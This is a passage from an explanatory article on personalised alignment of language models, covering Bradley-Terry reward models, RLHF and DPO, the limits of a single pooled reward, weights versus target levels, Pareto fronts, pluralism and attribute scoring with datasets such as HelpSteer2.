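# Attribute-conditioned preference models: aligning a language model to different users' preferences

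## Why one reward model cannot fit users who disagree

An attribute-conditioned preference model predicts which of several responses a particular person would prefer, given a description of that person. The description might be a set of weights on attributes such as correctness or formality, a learned list of numbers, or a paragraph of plain English. Developers use such models to adapt a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to users who want different things from it. Developers usually align a language model by pooling many people's choices and fitting one score for everybody, without using a description of each person.

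A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write this probability as π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. Alignment training changes π to make the responses people want more probable.

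### From preference pairs to a reward

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one a person chose. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology, a reason and a new date. The other suggests saying you were busy, since professors have to deal with it. The annotator picks the polite one.

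To turn such choices into numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Each response has a reward r(x, y), and the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose the polite response has reward 2.0 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that people choose the polite response 82% of the time. If the rewards were equal, it would predict 50%. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the prediction.

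Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula by modeling how one person chooses between two responses. The person perceives each response's reward plus a random error, and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. In this model, people pick the response with the lower reward only because of random error.

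The reward model is usually a converted language model. A language model turns each stretch of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. In the common design, which Lambert describes, a small added linear layer converts the embedding at the last token of the combined prompt and response into a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the pairs. With the rewards above, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose the polite response and 1.70 if the annotator chose the curt one.

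Developers keep some response pairs out of training to test the reward model. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the model gives a higher reward to the response the person chose, and random guessing would get about 50%.

### From a reward to a changed language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the fitted reward to train the language model. The language model generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π and the starting model π₀. This divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π₀. A larger β keeps π closer to π₀, even when moving further would increase the reward.

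The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, add that it preserves variety, since without it the model can collapse onto a few responses with high reward. They also exploit the fact that the objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

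where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless in practice. But solve the equation for r, subtract the reward of one response from that of another, and Z(x) cancels. What remains is β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) minus the same expression for y′. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this in place of the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model on the preference pairs directly. The separate reward model disappears, and so does the reinforcement learning. The assumption of a single reward stays, only now it is implicit in the language model's own probabilities.

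RLHF and related methods are now one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training. Lambert also lists training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. He says the preference stage mostly shapes style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Reasonable people differ about style, which makes using a single reward more awkward. In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking it, while a warmer one sympathises first. Either answer could annoy some users.

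### What pooling the users loses

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gives the example of a subjective question for which 51% of the audience prefer answer y and 49% prefer y′. Everyone is quite sure of their preference. A system that cannot tell users apart has two obvious policies.

Suppose 51% of users prefer answer y and 49% prefer y′. A single model can always give y, which makes 51% of users happy every time and 49% unhappy every time. Or it can sample the answers in proportion to their popularity, giving y in 51% of conversations and y′ in the rest. Then nobody is reliably happy, because users who prefer y get y′ 49% of the time and users who prefer y′ get y 51% of the time. The overall share of happy outcomes is 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02%, slightly below the 51% from always giving y.

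RLHF with a shared reward model ends up somewhere between these policies. If pooled choices split 51 to 49, the reward difference is log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. When the starting model finds the two answers equally likely, the exact solution above gives y 51% of the time at β = 1, which is proportional sampling. This rises to 60% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01. Changing β changes which users get the answer they didn't prefer and how often, but no setting satisfies more than 51% of users on average. Held-out accuracy on this pair also cannot exceed 51%, because a shared model must predict the same choice for everyone.

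The reward difference of 0.04 is also misleading, because a population in which every person is nearly indifferent, choosing y 51% of the time, would produce the same pooled data. Fitting one reward amounts to assuming that everyone is nearly indifferent. Kang (2026) writes in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that standard pipelines treat disagreement between users as noise rather than signal.

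Barreto and colleagues describe the loss as a game. The player picks one of two answers, y or y′, a user is then drawn at random, and the player scores a point if that user prefers the answer picked. Let z be the probability that a given user prefers y to y′, which varies from user to user, and let E[z] be its average over users. Picking y earns E[z] on average and picking y′ earns 1 − E[z], so the best possible average score is max(E[z], 1 − E[z]).

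Now change the order, so that the player sees who the user is before picking. For each user the best pick earns max(z, 1 − z), and the average score is E[max(z, 1 − z)]. For every user, max(z, 1 − z) is at least z, so its average is at least E[z]. It is also at least 1 − z for every user, so its average is at least 1 − E[z]. An average that is no smaller than either quantity is no smaller than the larger one:

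E[max(z, 1 − z)] ≥ max(E[z], 1 − E[z]).

Knowing the user before choosing never lowers the score and can raise it. The gain can differ even between populations with identical pooled data. In the 51/49 case, z is 1 for some users and 0 for the others, so the score rises from 0.51 to 1. In the population of near-indifferent people, z is 0.51 for everyone, so the score stays at 0.51.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the annotator's identity as "hidden context", information that affects the choice but is not given to the reward model. They prove that when such data covers more than two answers, fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the alternatives. Each comparison counts equally, however much the annotator cares about the result.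 In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from customers who mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly, but students who need the information may never find out how they could afford college.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward aligns the model with the majority group and ignores the minority. That is true of the Pell Grant case, but it isn't a general rule, because sometimes the winner is an answer hardly anyone wanted. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, construct a case with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. The rewards are theirs, and the last two rows follow by arithmetic:

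| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Comparisons won against the other lengths | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

DPO favours the medium summary, which has the lowest average reward and which no user type strongly wants. The margin is tiny, but it determines the ranking even with unlimited data. If each type got its favourite length, the average reward would be 3.

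The outcome is also unstable. In another of their examples, two equally common types of user disagree about answers 1 and 2, and a third answer makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison. Raising that share to 4% flips DPO's preference from answer 2 to answer 1, although no user has changed their mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that every preference-learning objective contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one.

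A designer could choose a better rule, such as maximising the average reward across types, which Shirali and colleagues favour. They show, however, that anonymous choices are not enough to learn it. They also defend using a single policy in some cases, such as when a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. But maximising the average still produces one compromise for everyone. In the summary example, the highest average reward for any single length is 1.33, less than half of what users could get if each were served separately.

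### When knowing the user gains nothing

The inequality means that knowing the user can't lower the score, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. The two sides are equal whenever all users are more likely than not to prefer the same response. If half of them prefer y with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.6, the best choice is y for everyone, and the score is 0.75 with or without knowledge of the user. Differences in the strength of a preference matter for this choice only if they put some users on the other side of 0.5. Barreto and colleagues show that when everyone agrees, a model that allows for individual differences can even be a disadvantage, because it may need more training examples to reach the same error.

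On real data, a personalized reward model may be only slightly more accurate than a shared one. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) define the "room for personalization" as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the consistency of each user's own choices. In one of their datasets, five annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. At least one annotator dissented on 49% of the pairs, but the majority's choice still matched each annotator's own 81% to 87% of the time. Dong and colleagues doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9. If that figure carries over to repeated comparisons, a perfect model of each annotator could add only a few percentage points of accuracy.

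The inequality also assumes that the player knows z, but a real system has to estimate it. Suppose 90% of users prefer y, and a system guesses each user's preference correctly 80% of the time. Acting on the guess satisfies 80% of users, while always giving y satisfies 90%. If the available information is unrelated to what the user wants, the system can gain nothing by using it.

Whether a system can learn how users' preferences differ depends partly on who the users are. Kang studies models in which users share one way of measuring responses but weight the measurements differently. Such a model can learn efficiently only if the users differ in enough ways for their choices to reveal every property of a response that could change which response is best. If they do, a simple learner's total loss from poor recommendations stays bounded however long it runs; otherwise, the loss grows at least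 logarithmically for every learner in a broad class. Kang suggests this may explain why models that ignore the user sometimes match or beat personalised ones in experiments.

Learning the differences at all requires one more column in the data: a label, which need not identify anybody, for the person who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues use such labels to learn features that all users share and a set of weights for each person. Dong and colleagues also compare simpler designs, including a separate reward model for every user and a single model that reads a user ID along with the prompt. All of them replace the shared reward r(x, y) with r(x, y, u), where u stands for whatever the model knows about the user, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

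P(y ≻ y′ | x, u) = σ(r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u)).

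## Serving different users compared with balancing objectives

Many researchers build rewards that combine several objectives, such as helpfulness and brevity, with a weight on each. A language model that accepts those weights is similar to one that accepts a description of a user, and some researchers treat balancing objectives and serving different users as one problem. The two share a formula, but they differ in where the weights come from and in what counts as success.

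### One formula, three problems

Suppose a developer can score every response on K attributes. Write r_k(x, y) for the score on attribute k and w_k for its weight. The weighted total is

r_w(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y).

The weights usually add up to 1, and none is negative.

In a fixed trade-off, the developer chooses one w and trains one policy for all users, maximising the average of r_w minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) criticise how engineers tend to choose w, which is to guess some weights, train, look at the behaviour, and adjust the weights until the behaviour seems acceptable. Engineers try only a few weightings this way, so they may miss a much better one. The effect of a change is also hard to predict, since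 doubling the weight on a power system's output needn't double the output. And the engineers end up guessing the preferences of the people who ought to be deciding, such as the government responsible for a reservoir.

In an adjustable trade-off, the developer prepares a policy π_w for every w, and somebody supplies w later. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a public transport system that aims to cut both journey times and pollution. The operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes constantly. Computing a new plan every day might take too long, so the planners compute a set of plans in advance that includes a best plan for every possible price. Each day, they use the plan that is best at that day's price. They don't have to infer the weights, because they can get them from the market price.

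In personalised alignment, the developer starts without w. Each user u has their own reward, which might be a weighted total with unknown weights w_u. *Spectral Souping* (2026) assumes this form for any new user. The developer sees only some of the user's choices, perhaps only a few, and has to estimate w_u from them. In the PRISM dataset, as used in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025), each new user supplied 14.5 preferences on average. If the attributes are also unknown, the developer has to learn the functions r_k from many users' choices at once.

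Serving different users also requires a different measure of success, which averages r(x, y, u) over the responses each user receives, then over users. Performing well for weightings of the objectives that no user has does not raise this score.

### The Pareto front

Suppose a specialist and a beginner both ask how vaccines work. There are three possible responses, each scored from 0 to 1 on detail and on plainness, meaning how easy it is to follow without training. The specialist gives detail a weight of 0.9 and plainness a weight of 0.1. The beginner's weights are reversed.

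| Response | Detail | Plainness | Specialist's total | Beginner's total | Total with average weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

A fixed trade-off with the average weights picks B, and each user gets 0.60. If the specialist received A and the beginner received C, each would get 0.83. B is the best choice if both users must receive the same response, so the loss comes from that requirement and not from averaging the weights.

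One response Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every attribute and strictly higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of responses that no other response dominates. A, B and C are all on it, since switching between any two of them raises one attribute and lowers the other. The same definition applies to policies, using their average scores. As long as users always want more of every attribute, a developer can discard everything off the front without knowing anyone's weights.

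A weighted sum can't always select every point on the front. B has the highest total when the weight on detail is between about 0.43 and 0.57. If B scored (0.5, 0.5) instead, it would still be on the front, but no weights would select it, because its total would always be 0.50 and either A or C would always total at least 0.55. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner choosing between three sites. Two are each rich in a different mineral, and the third has smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the third site, perhaps to please different clients, but if its deposits are poor enough, no weighted sum can represent that preference.

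Some objectives conflict much more often than others. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) measured how often two objectives favoured different responses in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Helpfulness and correctness did so in 3% of pairs, and helpfulness and brevity in 77%. If two objectives nearly always agree, one response will often be best on both, so the choice of weights changes little.

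Personalised alignment requires working out which point on the Pareto front suits each user, as well as finding the front. Suppose a system gives C to the specialist and A to the beginner. Both responses are on the front, but each user's score is 0.27, less than half of what B would have given them. Researchers often score a set of policies by its hypervolume, the size of the region of possible scores that the set dominates. For A, B and C, measured from (0, 0), the hypervolume is 0.48 however the system assigns the responses, so a developer could trace the front perfectly and still serve every user badly.

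### Weights and target levels

If we add a response D that scores 0.95 on both attributes, it dominates A, B and C, so the Pareto front contains only D. D has the highest weighted score for any non-negative weights that are not all zero. The specialist and the beginner then want the same response, so there is no need to tell them apart.

But suppose a third user finds a fully detailed answer tiring and a very plain one patronising, and so wants a moderate amount of each attribute, with a target level of 0.5 for both. A natural way to score a response for this user is by its distance from the target, where smaller is better.

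| Response | Total with weights (0.5, 0.5) | Distance from target (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.64 |

D ranks first by weights and last by distance, even though both columns use the same two numbers from the profile. A system that treats targets as weights would therefore give this user the worst available response.

Negative weights don't help, because a negative weight on detail means the user wants as little detail as possible, not a medium amount. In this example, no weights, positive or negative, put B ahead of all the others. B's scores are a weighted average of 43.75% of A's, 43.75% of C's and 12.5% of D's, so its weighted total is the same average of their totals and can't exceed the largest of them.

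Roijers and colleagues assume that more of an objective is always better, other things being equal. They say it is hard to think of a scoring rule that breaks this assumption without "a highly unnatural notion of reward". That seems right for journey times and pollution, but it is ordinary to want a middle level of detail or formality. They also point out that a planner who drops the assumption without replacing it can't discard any policy in advance. Here, keeping only the Pareto front would delete B, the best response for the third user.

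*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea of target levels to a 1950 paper by the psychologist Clyde Coombs. In Coombs's ideal-point model, people and options are points in the same space, and a person prefers whichever option is closer to their own point. Amos Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of his former teacher, contrasts money with temperature. It is natural to assume that everyone prefers more money to less, but people usually prefer a moderate temperature, and they differ about which one. Each person's preference peaks at one temperature and falls as it gets warmer or colder.

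Coombs explained the peak by arguing that as something increases, its benefits grow more slowly and its drawbacks grow faster. This fits the amount of detail in an explanation quite well. The first few paragraphs are useful, later ones add less, and each one tries the reader's patience more than the last.

The model also rules out some preferences. If political candidates differ only from left to right, then under the model, nobody would rank both the leftmost and the rightmost above the one in the centre. A developer could check whether users' choices violate this rule. If many users like both very short and very long answers but dislike medium ones, a profile with a single target length does not describe their preferences correctly.

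To predict noisy choices, Chen and colleagues put the squared distances into a probability formula. Write s(y) for a response's scores and t for the user's target levels. With the same function σ as in the Bradley-Terry model, the formula is

P(y ≻ y′ | t) = σ(‖s(y′) − t‖² − ‖s(y) − t‖²).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the negative squared distance as the reward. For the third user, the squared distances of B and D are 0.02 and 0.405, a difference of 0.385, so the formula predicts that this user picks B over D about 60% of the time. Multiplying the distances by a constant greater than 1 would raise that percentage.

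Weights and targets have a closer relationship than the example suggests. For one attribute with score s and target t,

−(s − t)² = 2ts − s² − t².

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels when comparing two of them. The remaining terms put a weight of 2t on the score and a weight of −1 on its square. A developer can therefore turn targets into weights by adding the squared scores as extra attributes. The negative weight on the squares allows a middle level to be preferred. If the target is far above any level a response can reach, the 2ts term dominates and the user always prefers more of the attribute, so the target acts roughly like an ordinary positive weight.

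Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, built a system that uses targets directly. One of their tests covers helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each with five levels, which makes 5⁵ or 3,125 profiles. A language model scores the candidate responses on every attribute, and the system picks the response whose scores are closest to the target. Ordinary reward models, which ignore the target, did about as well as random choice when averaged over the targets. They did much better when the target was the top level of every attribute than when it was the bottom level, as one would expect if their rewards treat more as better.

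The 3,125 profiles come from a grid, not a survey of users, and many are implausible because few people want an incoherent answer. The distance also counts every attribute equally, though someone may want a medium level of formality without caring about it much. A fuller profile would have both a target t_k and a weight w_k for each attribute, with a penalty of w_k(s_k − t_k)². Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work.

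The choice of attributes matters as well. The same families can be described by their numbers of boys and girls, or by their total number of children and the balance between boys and girls. In studies of family preferences across many countries, Clyde and Lolagene Coombs found that an ideal total and an ideal balance described people's preferences better than separate ideal numbers of boys and girls.

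### When users can simply set the weights

An adjustable trade-off is enough for personalised alignment when the attributes cover what users care about, the developer has scores for those attributes, and users can state their weights. The specialist could set weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with sliders on a settings page, and the model would use them without needing to learn from the specialist's choices. Users with targets could set those instead, provided the model treats them as targets.

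Stating the weights is probably the hardest part. Roijers and colleagues note that people must then weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. The right weights also depend on how the developer scales the scores. If detail is scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the specialist needs a different weight to express the same preference, and most users have no reason to know that.

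Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, study an intermediate case in which the attributes are known but each user's weights are not. They train one version of a model for each attribute, estimate the user's weights from pairwise choices, and average the versions' parameters using those weights. A user who has made no choices gets equal weights. After 100 choices per simulated user, the personalised model beat the equal-weight one in 91.7% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. For each simulated user, the same language model made the choices and judged the results. The results are therefore good evidence that the method can follow a consistent preference, but weaker evidence that it would please real people. Shen and colleagues tested the method with real people only in a proof of concept.

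Even a long list of choices may reveal little about the weights. D's total is 0.35 higher than B's for any weights that add up to 1, so the specialist and the beginner would both pick D over B, and that choice doesn't help tell them apart. A choice between A and C would help a great deal. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that choices give direct information about the weights only along the directions in which the compared responses differ.

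Even when an adjustable trade-off is set to a user's exact weights, the model may not give that user the best possible responses. Averaging model parameters in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1, for example, doesn't guarantee the best responses for someone with those weights. Shen and colleagues have to assume separately that it produces them.

The list of attributes may also be incomplete. If the beginner likes humour and two responses are equally detailed and plain, the system can't rank the funny one higher. Chen and colleagues similarly object to letting designers choose the attributes, because people's preferences are more complex than the designers' list. PAL instead learns its attributes from people's choices, but these attributes don't have names, so a user can't be expected to set their weights by hand.

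### Three forms of pluralism

Giving each user a different response is only one way to handle disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of pluralism for AI models:

- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
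- A steerably pluralistic model takes a perspective or attribute as an input and gives a response that faithfully reflects it.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population would.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate three kinds of pluralistic alignment with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton response covers expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping access as it is. A steerable model told to prioritise people with limited mobility explains and follows that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of the population hold the three positions, a distributional model gives the positions in those proportions.

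Personalised alignment is closest to steerable pluralism, with the preference profile as the input. But the definition by Sorensen and colleagues assumes the perspective is already known, while a personalised system often has to discover it.

A model can be distributionally pluralistic and still serve individual users poorly. In the earlier 51/49 case, proportional sampling matches the population exactly but often gives users the wrong answer. Wu and Bodhwani give a starker example with two groups of equal size, where members of one choose an option with probability 0.8 and members of the other with probability 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities between the groups still matches the overall rate of 50%, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points for each group, the same failure as giving C to the specialist and A to the beginner.

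An Overton response avoids the matching problem because everyone receives all the views. This works for opinions about streets, since one response can describe three policies. It works much less well for style, since one response can't be both 100 and 1,000 words long.

Sorensen and colleagues also propose benchmarks, two of which are close to the problems discussed here. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests an adjustable trade-off by steering a model to many weightings in turn and adding up how well it does on each. A jury-pluralistic benchmark gives each person their own reward function and combines the results, for instance by taking the average or the score of the worst-off person. In the formal definition, however, the whole jury judges the same response. If the jury is the specialist and the beginner, and only A, B and C are available, B wins on both measures, with an average of 0.60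 against 0.55 for A or C and a worst-off score of 0.60 against 0.27. Personalised alignment would need a version in which each juror judges the response given to them, and both figures could then reach 0.83.

### Whether steering by weights counts as personalisation

Rezk and colleagues distinguish sharply between multi-objective and personalised alignment. In multi-objective alignment, they say, the developer knows the attributes in advance and has a reward model for each. Personalised alignment has to learn hidden preferences from sparse data, and these preferences may concern anything from length to political values. They complain that some multi-objective methods are still called "personalization".

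*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (2026) makes a similar division but criticizes the other group, methods that learn a user vector from comparisons, because they don't expose the trade-off between objectives as methods that accept stated weights do. Hayes and colleagues show why a visible trade-off is useful with the example of a robot that breaks a vase. If its owner asks why, hearing that swerving would have lowered the total reward by 3.451 is little help. Hearing that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the dog by 0.5% is much more useful, because the owner can then disagree with the estimate or with the priority.

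Other researchers distinguish less sharply between serving different users and balancing objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez use MODPO, a version of DPO for several objectives, to train models with different weights on the objectives, and present the result as steerable pluralism because each person can pick the compromise they want. *MATO* (2026) combines the two terms as "multi-objective personalized alignment" and describes a system that starts from a user's stated preferences and adjusts the weights as it generates text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as part of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as related but separate, arguing that predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a system represents disagreement in a population.

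The disagreement is partly about terminology. A person who knows their weights and can enter them does get a personalised response, so Tsoi and Dönmez have a point. But the distinction that Rezk and colleagues draw matters more when judging evidence. An experiment that supplies the correct weights can show whether a model follows them, but not whether they could have been learned from a user's choices. The distinction doesn't settle every case, since Shen and colleagues start with known attributes and still have to learn the weights. It is more informative to ask what a method's developer has to supply for each user: weights, target levels, a written description or past choices.

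## Scoring responses on named attributes

A user's weights or target levels can be applied only after the responses have been scored on the relevant attributes, so systems with named attributes usually work in two steps. First, a model scores every response on every attribute. Then a rule combines the scores to pick a response. In a personalised system, the scores are normally the same for everyone and only the rule changes from user to user.

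### Human ratings in HelpSteer2

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe a dataset that the chipmaker Nvidia released for training such scorers. It has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. Most of the prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations. Human raters gave every response a whole number from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- Helpfulness is how useful the response is overall.
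- Correctness covers both accuracy and completeness.
- Coherence is how clear and self-consistent the response is.
- Complexity runs from language a child could follow to the language of an expert.
- Verbosity is how long or wordy the response is, given what the prompt calls for.

One example in the rating guidelines asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 for complexity and verbosity. A full sentence saying the same thing gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness and coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity.

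At least three raters from a pool of about 1,000 people in the United States scored each response. Nvidia and its contractor kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped prompts where the raters still differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. In all, they discarded about half of the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Agreement on coherence and complexity reached only 0.43.

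Discarding disagreement makes sense for a scorer that everyone will share, but it is awkward for personalisation. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between raters may reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is most likely for helpfulness, which the guidelines also call an "overall quality rating". Two users who agree on how long a response is may still disagree about whether it helped them.

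Nvidia built a reward model from the ratings by giving the usual design five outputs instead of one and training it to minimise the squared error against the human scores. Developers can also train the language model itself on such ratings, as Nvidia did with a method called SteerLM.

### Three ways to combine the scores

The simplest rule is a weighted sum of the attribute ratings, with fixed weights. For one of its reward models, Nvidia used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. With the human ratings above, "No" scores 7.6 and the full sentence scores 6.7, so "No" ranks higher.

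Wang, Dong and colleagues chose these weights by searching for the ones that worked best on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 response pairs, each labeled with the better response. The weights don't describe any particular user. With them, the model picked the better response 88.8% of the time. That figure is probably a little high because they chose the weights on the same test.

A second rule lets the weights depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a harmful answer, and hardly at all when a student wants help with algebra. Their model, ArmoRM, scores 19 attributes that they collected from several datasets, including the original HelpSteer. A small network called a gate reads the prompt's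 embedding and outputs a weight g_k(x) for each attribute. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The reward is

R(x, y) = g₁(x)r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)r′₁₉(x, y).

The r′ scores include a correction for length. Most of the 19 raw scores tended to rise with verbosity, and a gate without negative weights can't cancel this effect. So the model subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, chosen so that the adjusted score is uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes a bias if people don't want longer answers, but it removes part of a real preference for a user who does.

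ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, under a slightly different average, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model whose network it reused. It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the gate, because Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate on ten preference datasets and don't report a version with fixed weights on the same 19 scores.

ArmoRM is still a shared reward model because its gate sets the weights based on the prompt, not the user, so a specialist and a beginner who type the same question get the same weights. The gate also makes the model harder to analyse. With fixed weights, the calculation reduces to a single reward direction. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents software for inspecting reward models, warns that no single direction describes ArmoRM because the effective direction changes with each prompt.

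The third rule is to pick the response closest to a target. Dividing the ratings by 4 turns "No" into (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and the full sentence into (0.75, 1, 1, 0.25, 0.5). Suppose a user wants top marks on the first three attributes and medium complexity and verbosity, which makes the target (1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The full sentence is 0.35 away from this target and "No" is 0.71 away, so the choice switches to the full sentence even though the ratings are the same.

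### Asking a language model for the scores

Human ratings are expensive, and each new attribute requires new ones. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) used a language model to rate responses instead. They wrote 13 questions about a response, such as whether it is factually correct, gives enough detail or is too long. GPT-3.5 or a smaller open model, Flan-T5, answered each question with a number from 1 to 10. The researchers added the response's length as a fourteenth feature.

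The weights came from people's choices. Given preference pairs, Go and colleagues fitted one weight λ_c for each feature score r_c with the formula

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(Σ_c λ_c (r_c(x, y) − r_c(x, y′))),

which is the Bradley-Terry model with a weighted total as the reward. They then used the fitted model to pick the best of 16 responses, and asked another language model, Claude 2, to compare it with a random response from the same set. On a dataset of choices about helpfulness, the pick won 81% of the time with GPT-3.5's scores and 74% with Flan-T5's. An ordinary reward model of the same size as Flan-T5, trained on the same data, won 59%.

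Most of that advantage seems to come from asking a capable language model for an opinion, rather than from splitting the preference into parts. With Flan-T5, the win rate was 71% using the helpfulness question alone, 75% using six features and 74% using all fourteen, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

Having only 14 weights helps when data is scarce. When Go and colleagues fitted two copies of their model on separate data, the copies gave consistent scores once each had more than about 500 pairs, while the scores from ordinary reward models still diverged. They fitted one set of weights for everybody, but a developer could run the same regression on one person's choices. But 500 pairs is far more than the average of 14.5 that new users supplied in the PRISM experiments.

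### Picking the response nearest a target

Adams and colleagues' target-based system needs no fitted weights. It scores responses using a method they call few-shot comparative regression. For each attribute, the prompt gives a language model a short definition, five example questions with scored responses, and all the candidate responses together. The examples come from the training questions most similar to the new one, and together cover every level of the attribute. The model writes a sentence of reasoning about each candidate, followed by a score from 0 to 100. The system rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 before measuring the distances.

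To test it, they turned two existing datasets into benchmarks. The first uses 336 scenarios from the Moral Integrity Corpus, which pairs questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit with chatbot replies. For each reply, three annotators had each written a relevant moral rule, said whether the reply agreed with it, and marked which of six morals the rule involved: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each moral, an annotation counts as +1 if the reply agrees with a rule involving that moral, −1 if it disagrees, and 0 otherwise. The reply's level for that moral is (s + 3)/6, where s is the sum of the three annotations.

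One scenario asks whether to end a relationship amicably or burn all your bridges. All three annotators linked the amicable reply to care and said it agreed with their rule, so its care level is 1. Only one linked it to loyalty, which gives 0.67, and nobody linked it to sanctity, which gives 0.5. The levels therefore depend on how many annotators saw agreement or disagreement, and don't measure how caring or loyal a reply is. A level of 0.5 can mean either that the moral is irrelevant or that one annotator saw agreement and another saw disagreement.

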